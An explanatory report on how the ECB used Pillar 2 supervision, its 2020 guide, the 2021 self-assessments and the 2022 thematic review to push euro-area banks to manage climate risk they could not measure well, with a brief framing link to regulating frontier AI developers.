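# Climate risk in bank supervision: how the ECB used Pillar 2 on a risk it could not measure well, and what that means for regulators of frontier AI

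## Bank supervisory review and why climate risk is hard to measure

Bank supervisors check whether banks can absorb the losses their business may bring. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) has done this directly since 2014 for the roughly one hundred largest and most important banks, which EU law calls significant institutions. From 2020 the ECB pressed these banks to manage climate and environmental (C&E) risk, the chance that climate change, nature loss or the response to them causes a bank financial losses. Neither the banks nor the ECB's own staff could estimate those losses with much confidence. Regulators of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a comparable difficulty.

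### Capital and the three pillars

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. Suppose it has made €100 of loans, funded by €92 of deposits and €8 from its shareholders, which is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5, the capital shrinks to €3 and depositors lose nothing, but if they fail to repay €10, the capital is gone and the bank can no longer repay all its depositors. The strictest kind of capital, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits that the bank has kept.

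The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees international standards on how much capital banks should hold, and the EU writes them into its own law. The standards have three pillars. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital by formula, with each asset weighted according to its risk. A well-secured mortgage may count for about a third of its value, and a loan to an unrated company for all of it. The bank must hold CET1 capital of at least 4.5% of the weighted total. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank's own assessment of its risks and can demand more capital than the formulas require. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their risks so that investors can judge for themselves.

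A Pillar 1 formula is only as accurate as the loss records it is based on. Pillar 2 covers risks the formulas miss, such as too much lending in one region or weak managers. The ECB dealt with climate risk under Pillar 2.

### How the ECB reviews a bank

The yearly cycle starts with the bank's Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP). Under Article 73 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank must work out how much capital it needs for the risks to which it is "or might be" exposed. The words "or might be" matter for climate risk because most climate losses lie in the future. The ECB's *Guide on climate-related and environmental risks* (2020) is based partly on Article 73.

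A Joint Supervisory Team then challenges the bank's account. Each significant institution has its own team, with staff from the ECB and national supervisors. The team questions managers, compares the bank's figures with those of similar banks and can call for an on-site inspection. Its findings go into the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). In the SREP, the ECB scores the bank from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) on its business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital and its risks to liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time). The bank can comment on a draft decision before the ECB adopts it.

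The capital part of that decision contains a binding Pillar 2 requirement and, on top of it, non-binding Pillar 2 guidance. For 2026 the ECB (2025) put the overall CET1 requirement and guidance for the 105 banks in its review at 11.2% of risk-weighted assets. Pillar 2 requirements made up 1.2 percentage points of this and guidance 1.1; the rest is the Pillar 1 minimum and various buffers. A year later the ECB (2026) kept requirements broadly stable for 2027. Changes to an individual bank's requirement can be finer than anyone could defend for climate risk. Artea bankas (2025), a Lithuanian bank, announced a Pillar 2 requirement of 2.55%, which was 0.01 percentage points less than the year before. That figure covers all forms of capital, so it does not compare directly with the 1.2.

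The decision can also contain qualitative requirements, which are binding orders to fix a process or control and need no such number. The ECB already judges banks closely on other subjects that are hard to measure exactly, such as cyber security and information technology. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the latest SREP had found deficiencies in these areas at 92% of lenders and given poor scores to nearly three-quarters.

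### How climate change reaches a bank

Physical risk means losses from events and trends such as floods, heat and drought. Transition risk means losses from the move to a low-carbon economy, through policy, technology or changing demand. A transmission channel is the chain of causes from a flood or a carbon tax to a loss in a bank's accounts. The Basel Committee's *Climate-related risk drivers and their transmission channels* (2021) made the term standard among supervisors. The Committee reviewed the research and found no reason to create a new category of risk. Climate losses show up as credit, market, operational or liquidity losses, and banks already have departments for those. If climate change is a cause of familiar risks, the existing rules on those risks cover it, and a supervisor can act without waiting for a new law.

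If a storm floods a coastal town, a bank that holds mortgages there faces credit risk in two ways. Some households lose income or face repair bills, and stop paying. The houses that secure the loans also fall in value, so the bank recovers less when it sells them. The Basel Committee cites Ortega and Taspinar's study of New York after Hurricane Sandy, which found that prices in flooded neighbourhoods dropped by nearly 20%. Three years later, homes there were still worth 10% less than homes in neighbourhoods that had stayed dry.

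The same storm can hurt the bank in other ways. Customers withdraw savings to pay for repairs, which drains the bank's funding (liquidity risk). Water gets into a branch or a data centre (operational risk). Nervous investors mark down securities tied to the area, including some the bank owns (market risk).

Insurance reduces a bank's exposure to climate damage only while the cover lasts. The Basel Committee's *Climate-related financial risks* (2021), a companion report on measurement, separates gross exposure, which ignores insurance, from net exposure, which accounts for it. It does so because insurers tend to raise premiums, add exclusions or stop covering a region when claims rise. A mortgage can run for decades, but a home insurance policy usually runs for one year, so a bank that looks only at its net exposure is relying on renewals that are not guaranteed.

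A loan to a coal-power company can go bad without any damage from the weather. If a government introduces a carbon tax, the company's costs rise, its profits fall and it struggles to repay. If the bank holds the power plant or a coal mine as security, that property also loses value, perhaps permanently, and is then called a stranded asset. McGlade and Ekins, whose work the Basel Committee cites, calculated that over 80% of the world's coal reserves would have to stay in the ground from 2010 to 2050 to hold warming to 2°C. If the bank owns the company's bonds, they may reprice abruptly. The company may also draw on its credit line just when it gets into trouble, and the bank's reputation may suffer for having financed it.

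There is less evidence for this second channel. When the Committee wrote in 2021, banks had not yet suffered material losses from the transition, and nearly all the estimates came from scenarios. Prices provided some evidence, as studies found that credit had become more expensive for polluting companies after the 2015 Paris Agreement.

### The expected-loss calculation

For ordinary credit risk, banks have a standard sum:

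expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover if that happens. Exposure is the amount owed when the borrower defaults.

Suppose the coastal portfolio holds 1,000 mortgages of €200,000 each, €200 million in all, on houses worth €250,000 each. In a normal year, 1% of the borrowers default. When the bank repossesses a house and sells it quickly, it gets 70% of the house's value after costs, or €175,000. It therefore loses €25,000, or 12.5% of the loan. The expected loss is 1% × 12.5% × €200 million, or €250,000 a year. The bank can cover that from the interest it charges, and it holds capital to cover losses in much worse years.

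If a flood causes house prices to fall by 20%, as they did after Hurricane Sandy, a sale brings in €140,000 and the bank loses €60,000 on each bad loan.

| Year | PD | LGD | Exposure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 12.5% | €200 million | €250,000 |
| Flood, prices down 20% | 1% | 30% | €200 million | €600,000 |
| Flood, prices down 20%, defaults doubled | 2% | 30% | €200 million | €1,200,000 |

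House prices fell by a fifth, and the loss on each bad loan more than doubled, because the bank loses money only if the sale price drops below the debt. A modest error in estimated prices therefore causes a large error in estimated loss given default (LGD).

The bank can read only one of the three inputs, the exposure, off its books, and even that is uncertain for a company with an unused credit line. The doubling of defaults in the example is a guess, and the 20% comes from one storm in one city. The formula also leaves out the chance that the flood happens at all. If that chance is one in a hundred each year, the expected loss averaged over flood years and normal years is about €260,000, hardly more than before. If it is one in ten, the figure is €345,000. A bank that believed the lower estimate could more or less ignore the flood risk, but one that believed the higher estimate ought to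 charge more for its mortgages. Averages also hide that a flood hits the whole town in the same week, whereas ordinary defaults are more scattered. For the coal loan, the missing number is the chance of a carbon tax, which no table of past defaults contains.

### Why the usual models fail

Banks normally estimate probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) from records of old loans, then check the estimates against later defaults. The Basel Committee observed that climate change has so little precedent that past experience is of very little use in judging the size of the risk. Collecting more records would be of limited help, because data on how floods affected house prices under the old climate, sea walls and insurance terms may mislead about their effect under new conditions. Banks also cannot run their usual check, because most of the losses they would test the model against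 have not happened yet.

Another difficulty is that a bank's capital plan typically looks about three years ahead, and many of its loans end not long after that, while the ECB expected C&E risks to materialise mainly in the medium to long term. Short loans offer limited protection because banks typically renew or extend them, as the ECB noted in a footnote to its guide, so a bank's exposure to a coal company, for example, can outlast the original contract. The transition could also come faster than anyone planned. But longer-term risks are harder to model. Someone modelling a thirty-year period has to decide how to discount distant losses and what the bank will look like by then, and both choices can change the result a great deal.

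Whether the coal company survives depends largely on which policies governments adopt, when, and how suddenly. Modellers therefore write scenarios, which are consistent stories about how the future might go, usually without assigning them probabilities. The results vary widely. In one exercise that the Basel Committee describes, the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative estimated that a portfolio of 30,000 listed companies could lose about 13% of its value in a transition that held warming to 1.5°C. Dietz and colleagues put the loss in the worst 1% of outcomes at 9.2% of global financial assets if warming stayed below 2°C, and 16.9% if emissions continued as usual. These figures measure different things, and a bank can't learn much about its own loan book from any of them. Nor can a bank safely model the two kinds of risk separately and add them up, because worse floods make abrupt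 climate policy more likely.

Tipping points make climate risk even harder to measure. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and does not return, even if the original cause goes away. Extrapolating from earlier data gives the wrong answer past that point. Models that treat each hazard separately also miss the combined effect of compounding events, such as a drought followed by torrential rain. In *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks*, Elderson (2025), vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, relayed experts' warning that models of physical risk leave out both, and may therefore severely underestimate the danger. Elderson added that the latest projection of lost global output if climate action falters was three times as high as projections from a few years earlier. The errors so far seem to be mostly underestimates, which is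 useful to know but does not tell a bank how much to add to its estimates.

Even with a perfect model, a bank would lack some of the data it needs. Flood risk can change from one street to the next, so the bank needs the exact location of each house it lends against. For a company, it needs the locations of factories and suppliers, and data on emissions. The Basel Committee found gaps in the quantity and quality of the data that clients report, particularly smaller firms. Banks can use industry averages instead, but these don't distinguish a power company that burns coal from one that runs wind farms.

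Experts also disagree about the effects themselves. The Basel Committee describes two studies of farming that reached different conclusions, and a bank that lends to farmers in the Midwest could cite either. Schlenker and Roberts projected that yields of corn, soybeans and cotton would fall by the end of the century. Deschênes and Greenstone projected almost no harm to American corn and soybean yields, and a 4% rise in farm profits.

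Barnett and colleagues argue that better models and data could narrow the uncertainty, while Pindyck argues that a good part of it may remain. Banks have made partial progress. In July 2025, five years after the ECB began to press them, Elderson reported that they still struggled to quantify the risk in certain areas, and that three-quarters did not yet cover all material climate and nature-related drivers in their ICAAPs.

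Losses may also be modest for many banks. *Climate Risks in Banking Risk Drivers*, a training text from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, says the impacts are not yet material for most banks but may become so faster than expected. A sceptical bank can therefore point to its clean loss record, and the supervisor has no figure with which to refute it. The supervisor can still ask whether the bank has laid a flood map over its mortgages, or has asked the coal company how it would cope with a carbon tax, and anyone can check the answer. But a bank might do all of this diligently and still misjudge the risk by a factor of ten, and supervisors and researchers disagree about whether banks should attempt a figure at all. The ECB's cases test whether a supervisor can enforce good management of a risk whose size neither side can establish.

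## The ECB's 2020 guide and the banks' 2021 self-assessments

The ECB had to define good climate risk management before it could judge how banks were doing. In surveys before the guide, it found that banks mostly treated climate change as corporate social responsibility. The majority had some sustainability policy, but most had no tools to assess how climate change could affect their balance sheets.

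The ECB (2020) published the final guide on 27 November 2020 and applied it immediately. Banks would rate themselves against it and draw up plans in early 2021, and supervisors would review the banks' practices in full in 2022.

### The 13 expectations

The guide contains 13 supervisory expectations, which are published, non-binding statements of what the supervisor regards as sound practice under existing law. In the table, CRD is the Capital Requirements Directive, whose Article 73 requires banks to assess their capital needs, and CRR is its companion, the Capital Requirements Regulation.

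| Group | What the ECB expects a bank to do | Existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Business model and strategy | 1. Understand how C&E risks affect the markets it works in | CRD 73, 74 |
| | 2. Take those risks into account in its strategy | CRD 73, 74 |
| Governance and risk appetite | 3. Have its board oversee C&E risks | CRD 74, 91 |
| | 4. Include them in its risk appetite | CRD 74 |
| | 5. Divide responsibility among business units, risk and compliance staff, and internal audit | CRD 74 |
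| | 6. Report data on them to the board | CRD 74 |
| Risk management | 7. Identify and quantify them, and manage them as drivers of existing risks | CRD 73 |
| | 8. Consider them when granting and monitoring loans | CRD 79 |
| | 9. Consider possible harm to its operations, reputation and legal position | CRD 85 |
| | 10. Monitor their effect on its market investments | CRD 83 |
| | 11. Review its stress tests with a view to including them, if material | CRD 73 |
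| | 12. Check whether they could drain its cash | CRD 86 |
| Disclosure | 13. Publish meaningful information on those it considers material | CRR 431, 432 |

The other expectations depend heavily on Expectation 7, because a bank cannot limit or price a risk that it has not identified. To meet it, a bank mainly has to produce a materiality assessment, a documented judgement of which C&E risks could matter to it, where and over what period. The ECB wants the assessment to cover every business area, under various scenarios, in the short, medium and long term. For example, a bank with mortgages on coastal property would have to write down how a flood could lead to losses on them and how those losses would affect its overall risk. The bank may conclude that the risk is not material, but it then has to justify that conclusion with documented qualitative and quantitative evidence.

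The bank is also not allowed to leave out a risk because it is hard to quantify or because data are missing. Where methods are immature, it can use proxies that rest on plausible assumptions. *The state of climate and environmental risk management in the banking sector* (2021), the ECB's report on the self-assessments, describes one bank's rough indicator of physical risk, which could include the percentage of the population living less than five metres above sea level. Such an indicator doesn't estimate losses, but the bank can use it to decide where to look first. Under Expectation 7, a bank that considered its flood losses small had to give its grounds, so the ECB didn't need to prove that they would be large.

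Expectation 4 concerns risk appetite, the amount of each risk that a bank is willing to accept. To meet it, a bank needs to show that it has defined C&E risks in its list of risks, tracks them with indicators, sets limits on those indicators and has a procedure for when it breaches a limit. The ECB wanted numbers, but accepted qualitative statements while a bank developed them. The numbers can be simple measures of exposure. One bank in the ECB's 2021 report sorted its lending by sensitivity to C&E risks and added up the amounts in the two most sensitive classes. Once the total reached a threshold, the bank took on no more business in those classes. A supervisor can check whether a bank keeps to such a limit, even if nobody knows how much the bank would lose on the loans.

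Expectation 8 applies the same thinking to lending and covers the inputs to the expected-loss formula. The bank has to form an opinion on how C&E risks affect a borrower's chance of default. When it values property that secures a loan, it should consider the building's location and energy efficiency, which affect how much it would recover if the borrower defaulted. It should also watch for concentrations, such as many mortgages on one flood plain. Its loan prices should reflect the costs of these risks. In a coal company's loan file, for example, a supervisor could look for an opinion on how the company would cope with tighter climate policy, a risk rating consistent with that opinion, and an interest rate consistent with the rating.

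The ECB gave examples of how banks were approaching climate risk. One bank was developing a "shadow" probability of default, a second estimate that includes climate risk and appears next to the ordinary one. A large gap between the two would prompt the bank to consider action. Another bank charged less for mortgages on energy-efficient homes, reasoning that a portfolio of such homes was less vulnerable to transition risk.

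### Why the ECB did not need a new law

The ECB tied its expectations to articles already in force, as the last column of the table shows, so the guide created no new duty. Those articles cover climate change because it acts through risks that banks must already manage. The ECB added only its interpretation of how the wording of Article 73, "sound, effective and comprehensive", applies to climate risk.

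This let the ECB begin at once, but it could enforce only the law behind the guide, not the guide itself. To make a bank do a materiality assessment, the ECB would have to argue that the bank fell short of Article 73 or 74 without one, and the bank could answer that it met the article in some other way. The ECB accepted that practices other than those it described might be sound. It was firmer in its 2021 report, which warned that many banks would still be out of line in the near future with "the regulatory framework as interpreted in the light of the supervisory expectations". The guide was still not binding, but the ECB now used it to judge whether banks complied with the binding rules.

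Some respondents to the consultation argued that, if climate change was only a driver of known risks, banks should not have to assess its materiality. The ECB disagreed and stated in the final guide that materiality assessments should explicitly include climate-related and environmental risks. Otherwise, a bank could have said that its ordinary credit-risk assessment already covered climate risk, and a supervisor would have had no separate document to check.

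### What respondents objected to

The ECB had published a draft of the guide in May 2020 and taken comments until 25 September. It received 798 comments from 49 respondents. Banks and industry associations sent 504 of them, and consultancies, campaign groups and research institutes sent nearly all the rest. The ECB's *Feedback statement* (2020) sorts the main comments into 105 points. The ECB changed the guide in response to about half of these, mostly by clarifying a term or adding an example or reference.

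The ECB conceded little on timing. Respondents asked for a phase-in, with a date for each expectation or the freedom to choose their own order, and some wanted to deal with climate risk before other environmental risks. The ECB replied that all the expectations rested on law that already applied, which left little room for a transition period. It did postpone the start of banks' reporting on gaps from the end of 2020 to early 2021. The final text also allowed banks to describe arrangements for meeting the expectations "progressively", so in practice they had some time.

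The complaints about data were harder to dismiss. Banks lacked figures on their clients' Scope 3 emissions, which arise among a company's suppliers and customers. Methods for building scenarios and quantifying risk were also still immature. The ECB acknowledged the gaps and promised to discuss them with each bank. But it refused to add a caveat that the disclosure expectations applied only as far as clients' information was readily available, and clarified instead that banks could use proxies. Another objection was that quantitative tools might not capture the main uncertainties, and that building them could divert resources from tools that banks could use immediately. The ECB answered that banks could combine qualitative and quantitative tools, but it still asked for numbers, even rough ones, and recommended scenario analysis in particular.

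Respondents also asked for a threshold above which a risk would count as material, which would have made the guide easier to apply and spared some banks much of the work. The ECB declined to set one, because a small bank can be extremely vulnerable if it lends mainly in one exposed region or industry. It made concessions on some smaller questions of proportionality. Banks now had to check only that information from clients was plausible, and to consider C&E risks at "all relevant stages" of granting a loan rather than "all stages". The draft had also required banks to publish information "as a minimum in line with" European Commission guidelines. The ECB changed this to "with due regard to" after respondents pointed out that the draft wording seemed to require all 21 indicators in those guidelines.

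One of the changes, however, made the guide stricter for banks. The draft only "encouraged" banks to monitor how C&E factors affected their market investments. When respondents asked why this wording was milder than for other risks, the ECB changed "encouraged" to "expected".

Respondents disagreed about the guide's legal status. Some wanted the ECB to state more clearly that the guide was not binding, and to promise that a bank's failure to meet an expectation would not affect its capital requirement. Others wanted something more binding because they thought the matter was urgent. The ECB repeated that the guide did not bind banks and said it did not intend unmet expectations to affect capital requirements immediately. But it did not rule out supervisory action in individual cases.

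### How the banks rated themselves

The self-assessment covered 112 significant institutions with combined assets of €24 trillion. In February 2021 the ECB collected a first questionnaire, in which each bank compared its practices with the 13 expectations and reported whether it considered C&E risks material. In a second questionnaire, in May, each bank set out what it planned to do and by when. Banks also sent supporting documents such as risk appetite statements, lending policies and risk analyses. ECB and national supervisors assessed all this against 129 detailed objectives, and the Joint Supervisory Teams discussed the results with their banks from August.

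The banks judged that 90% of the practices they reported met the expectations only partially or not at all. The ECB reached a similar view, finding that none of the 112 banks was close to full alignment, and called the banks candid. They probably risked fairly little by being candid, since the ECB had said that gaps would not immediately affect capital requirements, while a bank that exaggerated could be contradicted by its own documents.

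The ECB's figures for individual practices are more informative than the overall rating. Banks had made the most progress on steps they could take by amending a policy or naming someone responsible, and far fewer had taken the steps that would affect what they lent or charged.

| Subject | Formal step | Share of banks | Step closer to a decision | Share of banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Gave the board responsibility for C&E risks | 43% | Included C&E risks in risk reports to the board | 14% |
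| Strategy | Covered C&E risks in strategy-setting procedures | 40% | Used scenario analysis to set strategy | 11% |
| Risk appetite | Defined C&E risks in the list of risks | 54% | Put a numerical limit on an indicator | 5% |
| Lending | Covered C&E risks in lending policies for sectors | 46% | Reflected C&E risks in loan prices | 16% |

Even the 16% figure may overstate the banks' progress. Most of those that varied their loan prices did so by offering discounts, for example to borrowers who met sustainability targets, and the ECB could not always tell whether the discounts were related to risk.

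The 16 banks with more than €500 billion in assets at least partially met the expectations in over 80% of cases. Smaller banks had generally made less progress, with some exceptions.

The answers also let the ECB test banks' explanations. Many banks blamed slow progress on a lack of data, which was partly fair. But only 7% had an approach for working out which data they needed and how to fill the gaps. A lack of data doesn't excuse this, because a bank can list the climate data it needs before it has any.

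### Why a bank may find no risk

Half of the banks expected C&E risks to affect them materially within three to five years, and most of these expected the effect to continue beyond that. Another 8% saw a material risk only in the longer term. The remaining 41% either reported no material risk or had not assessed it. The ECB reviewed the assessments behind these answers and found that none of the banks reporting no material risk had an adequate one. Some had made too little use of the available data and had not developed proxies for what they could not quantify. Others had left out physical risk, transition risk or some of the conventional risk types. Almost all the banks that had done a thorough assessment expected a material effect within three to five years.

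Suppose two banks each hold 1,000 mortgages. One checks every address against a flood map and finds no house at risk. The other has never looked up where the houses are. Both can truthfully write on a questionnaire that they know of no material flood risk, but the second bank's answer is no evidence that its risk is low. A supervisor can tell the two apart by asking for the flood map. In 2021 the second bank was the more typical one, since only a few banks considered a property's location when valuing it as collateral.

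This problem is less serious with a familiar risk such as ordinary defaults, because a bank that ignored them would soon see the missed payments in its accounts. But a bank that does not look for climate risk may go years before anything reveals the mistake. It also has some reason not to look, since finding a material risk creates more work under several of the other expectations.

The 2021 results do not prove that every bank had a material climate risk. The banks that assessed their exposure most thoroughly included most of the largest ones, and some may have done so because they already suspected a problem. The ECB also decided which assessments were adequate. Its guide required banks to justify a finding of no material risk, so it may have judged those findings more strictly than others. Without a common threshold, "material" could mean a large loss at one bank and a modest one at another.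 The self-assessments were much better evidence of what banks had done than of how much they could lose.

Banks had paid even less attention to other environmental risks, such as pollution and the loss of species, and only 6% had assessed whether these were material. If the pattern for climate risk held here too, the other 94% had little basis for an opinion either way.

Nearly every bank submitted a plan to improve, but only a third of the plans were at least broadly adequate. Many had no interim milestones or did not explain how the bank would do what it promised. Over half of the banks had no concrete plans to include climate-related and environmental risks in their business strategy, although half expected these risks to have a material effect within their current planning period. Some banks did not plan to finish even a materiality assessment before the end of 2023, three years after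 the guide came into effect. About a fifth of the banks had both large gaps and plans that the ECB did not find credible.

The ECB sent each bank a letter listing its main shortcomings and showing how it compared with its peers. For some banks, it also planned to include a qualitative requirement in the 2021 SREP decision, which would make part of the non-binding guide binding on them. The others had until the 2022 review to show progress.

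## The 2022 thematic review and the deadlines it set

In 2021 the ECB judged banks mainly on their own answers, documents and plans. In 2022 it also tested whether they did what their documents described. It used a thematic review, which examines many banks on one subject with one scoring method so that supervisors can compare them. The review covered 107 significant institutions and 79 smaller banks that national authorities supervise directly, with combined assets of €25 trillion. The ECB published the results in November in *Walking the talk* (2022), and most of the report's figures concern the 107 larger banks.

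### How supervisors scored each bank

The ECB split the review into modules. All 107 large banks went through four core modules, on materiality assessment, business strategy, governance and risk appetite, and the risk management framework. Three more modules each covered one type of risk, and a bank took them only if they suited its size and business. Credit risk applied to 94 banks, operational risk to 50, and market risk to 19, mainly global banks, investment banks and asset managers. The 79 smaller banks had a lighter programme, in which all of them did the materiality module but only 23 did credit risk. Together the modules tested the first ten of the guide's 13 expectations and, to a limited extent, the twelfth. The ECB examined stress testing and disclosure separately.

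The ECB's *Thematic review on climate-related and environmental risks, 2022* (2022), a set of slides for the industry, describes the steps of the review. Banks received a questionnaire in January 2022 and had until 18 March to return it. They had to state whether they met each expectation (yes, mostly, partially or no), attach documents as evidence, and update the plans they had submitted in 2021. Each bank's Joint Supervisory Team then scored the material using detailed common guidance and interviewed the bank. A "horizontal" team working across all the banks supported the supervisors and compared each bank with its peers. Each bank could comment on its draft findings, and in a final meeting its supervisors showed it a confidential chart of how it compared with the others.

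The supervisors scored practices on three dimensions.

| Dimension | What supervisors asked | Scores, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Does the practice exist, and how good is it? | Red flag, basic, emerging, leading |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it cover every portfolio and risk driver that is material or likely to be? | Not comprehensive, major gaps, minor gaps, comprehensive |
| Effectiveness | Does the bank carry it out? | Not effective, partially effective, mostly effective, effective |

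The 2021 exercise had dealt mainly with soundness. The ECB added the other two dimensions because it had noticed banks developing practices that left out some of their main portfolios and countries. A bank can do well on one dimension and badly on the others. For example, it might have an excellent flood model but run it only on mortgages in one country, and its loan officers might never use the results.

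### Testing policies against client files

A bank's documents can't show whether it follows its policies when it makes decisions about actual clients, so supervisors held between one and four case-study interviews with each bank. One interview covered the bank's overall approach, and any others dealt with particular risks. For the interviews on particular risks, supervisors picked some of the bank's largest clients that might be at elevated risk and asked for the files. The ECB's plan had also allowed banks to propose their own cases. The supervisors' choices were a harder test, because a bank would naturally choose clients it had handled well.

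To find suitable clients, the ECB used a dataset from outside the banks that listed companies' physical production capacity and their production plans for the next five years. An open-source tool called PACTA compared these with climate scenarios.

One anonymised example is a power company that uses coal, gas, hydro and renewables, with hydro and renewables making up less than 30% of its capacity. It had expanded its coal capacity in 2021 and had no concrete plans to add any other kind until 2025. The supervisors compared these plans with a scenario in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. In that scenario, renewables and hydro grow rapidly while coal and gas shrink, so the company's plans were clearly inconsistent with it. The ECB considered the company's transition risk elevated, since governments that pursue the Paris Agreement are likely to adopt policies that hurt such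 companies.

The supervisors then read the bank's credit file and asked whether the bank had identified the risk, how it had assessed it and what it had done to reduce it. For example, if the file described the company as a diversified energy producer with low climate risk, they could point to the new coal capacity and ask how the bank had reached that view.

This comparison does not show how likely the company is to default. The company suffers only if policy or markets move towards the scenario, which the ECB described as narrow but achievable. If governments delay, the coal plants may earn enough to repay every loan. The bank might also have a good answer, such as that its loan ends in two years and it does not intend to renew. But supervisors could use outside evidence to identify a risk, and check the file to see whether the bank had considered it, without settling how likely the company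 was to default.

Supervisors judged documented practices only partially effective or ineffective at 55% of the banks. Only 13% of banks got the top score. Some banks had declared relevant clients out of scope. Others had information about a client's climate risk but didn't use it in the credit decision, or hadn't applied their policies to large parts of the portfolio. Elderson (2022) wrote in *Banks need to be climate change proof* that banks had sometimes exempted even notorious polluters from their policies, and that certain banks had ignored clear warnings from their own specialists. The ECB also found banks that used purchased estimates of buildings' energy ratings in scenario analyses even though they had the actual certificates on file.

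Supervisors looked at only a few client files per bank and sought out clients at elevated risk. The 55% is therefore a poor guide to how banks treat an average borrower, but these clients are the right ones for testing a policy meant to catch risky clients.

Some of the banks' targets and limits also had little practical effect. About two-thirds of banks now had an initial set of climate indicators in their risk appetite statements, up from less than a fifth in 2021. But some that planned to phase out an activity had set the limit well above their current exposure. A bank with €2 billion of coal loans and a limit of €3 billion, for example, could lend another €1 billion without breaching it. A supervisor who checks only that a limit exists will miss this, but can find it by comparing the limit with the current exposure, and the bank has both numbers. Similarly, 74% of banks had performance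 indicators for their climate strategy, but only about 14% had a process for taking corrective action when they missed them.

### Good methods with large gaps

Banks had made progress since 2021. More than 85% now had at least basic practices in most areas. This was a modest standard, because *Walking the talk* (2023), the ECB's later slides for the industry, put "most areas" as at least half of the expectations. A bank with basic practices had typically mapped its exposures for the first time, assigned responsibilities, chosen some indicators and written a strategy for reducing part of the risk. Over 80% of banks had analysed which data they lacked and set out how they would follow this up. Around 10% had made no material progress.

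The results for coverage were much worse. Supervisors found blind spots in the materiality assessments of 96% of banks, meaning that the bank had overlooked an important sector, region or risk driver. The gaps were major at 60% of those banks. Only about a third of banks considered both the next five years and the period beyond when they assessed credit risk, and only about one in ten did so for market and operational risk. Some banks had left out main business lines or countries because they were starting with a pilot elsewhere, and others had done so without a good explanation.

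Coverage also varied widely by risk driver. The table shows the share of banks that considered selected drivers when assessing three types of risk.

| Risk driver | Credit risk | Market risk | Liquidity risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and regulation | 87% | 66% | 54% |
| Technology | 70% | 45% | 36% |
| Floods and sea-level rise | 83% | 40% | 44% |
| Storms and hurricanes | 55% | 35% | 33% |
| Water stress | 53% | 29% | 29% |
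| Biodiversity loss and land-use change | 37% | 25% | 24% |

These percentages come from the banks' own questionnaires and count any assessment, however poor, so they probably overstate how well the banks assessed their risks. Most banks had assessed how new climate policy or a flood could affect their borrowers, but far fewer had assessed whether a flood could drain their deposits.

The ECB used a mortgage lender to illustrate a major gap. The lender also has a small portfolio of loans to companies, and the only C&E risk it manages is the transition risk of those companies. Its method for doing so may be among the best in the sector, but it has not assessed whether energy-inefficient homes will lose value, or whether floods threaten the homes or the companies' premises. If it had €9 billion in mortgages and €1 billion in company loans, it would have examined 90% of its lending for no C&E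 risk at all, and the other 10% only for transition risk. Even a rough check of where the houses are could help more than refining the company model.

If the ECB had scored only soundness, and not coverage as well, it might have praised this lender. Smaller banks did worse than large ones overall, but they were generally better at covering all their material portfolios and risk drivers, probably because they had fewer business lines.

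The share of banks reporting that C&E risks were material for them also rose, from 56% in 2021 to 80% (86 of 107) in 2022. Loan books rarely change that much in a year, so most of the increase must come from how banks assessed the risk or answered the question. The ECB thought better assessments were the likely reason. If so, the increase weakens one doubt about the 2021 results, that the banks with the largest exposures might simply have been the ones that looked hardest. But banks had also learned that a finding of no material risk attracted criticism, and some may have changed their answers to avoid it. The ECB's figures do not separate the two explanations.

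The other 21 banks did not report a material exposure. Supervisors found that none of them had comprehensively covered its main risk types and portfolios, but hardly any bank in the review had. If 96% of the 107 banks had blind spots, only about four had none. If those four were spread at random among the banks, there was roughly a 40% chance that none would be among the 21. The 21 banks had not done enough work to support their conclusion, but the finding is weak evidence that they had looked less carefully than other banks, and it doesn't show whether their conclusion was wrong.

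### Letters, deadlines and binding requirements

The ECB sent every large bank a letter listing its shortcomings, more than 25 on average, with a deadline for fixing each one. A shortcoming might be that the bank had set no indicators for material climate risks in its risk appetite statement, or that it had not defined what its risk and compliance staff should do about those risks.

When the ECB (2022) announced the results on 2 November 2022, it also published three milestones that it expected banks to reach as a minimum:

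- by the end of March 2023, a sound and comprehensive materiality assessment;
- by the end of 2023, C&E risks included in strategy, governance and risk management;
- by the end of 2024, all the expectations in the guide met, including those on stress testing and the ICAAP.

The ECB gave some banks slightly more time, usually with intermediate steps, and others less, for instance because of their risk profile. It did not accept the lack of a materiality assessment as an excuse for slow progress in other areas. In effect, banks now had the kind of staggered timetable that respondents to the 2020 consultation had wanted, but two years later and with a final date.

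Many of the dates came from the banks. If a bank's plan dealt with a shortcoming adequately and within a reasonable time, the ECB took the bank's date into account. Otherwise it set a date after comparing plans across the sector. In more than 80% of cases, banks intended to finish by the end of 2023, a year before the final deadline. In a speech in June 2024, the ECB described the deadlines as building on "what banks themselves considered reasonable". A bank could hardly call a date impossible if it or most of its peers had planned to finish sooner. But the dates reflected how fast banks thought they could work, and nobody had established whether that was fast enough for the risk.

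The letters were not binding, but if a bank had severe weaknesses, with shortcomings across a whole module, the ECB could add a binding qualitative requirement to its SREP decision. In November the ECB said more than 30 banks had such requirements. The ECB's *Aggregated results of SREP 2022* (2023) later counted more than 40 requirements at 30 banks. About a quarter concerned governance, and most of the others concerned the business model, credit risk or a combination of the three.

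In the ECB's stylised example of a case that would lead to such a requirement, a bank has no sound materiality assessment and no plan to carry one out. It has made nobody responsible for C&E risks and intends to deal with this only by the end of 2024. The ECB orders it to complete a qualitative and quantitative assessment, covering every type of risk it might face, by 31 March 2023. By 31 December 2023 the bank must also monitor physical and transition risks with adequate metrics, and include the material ones in its risk appetite and its division of responsibilities. The order rests on the national law that implements Articles 74 and 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, which deal with governance and the treatment of risks, rather than on the non-binding guide.

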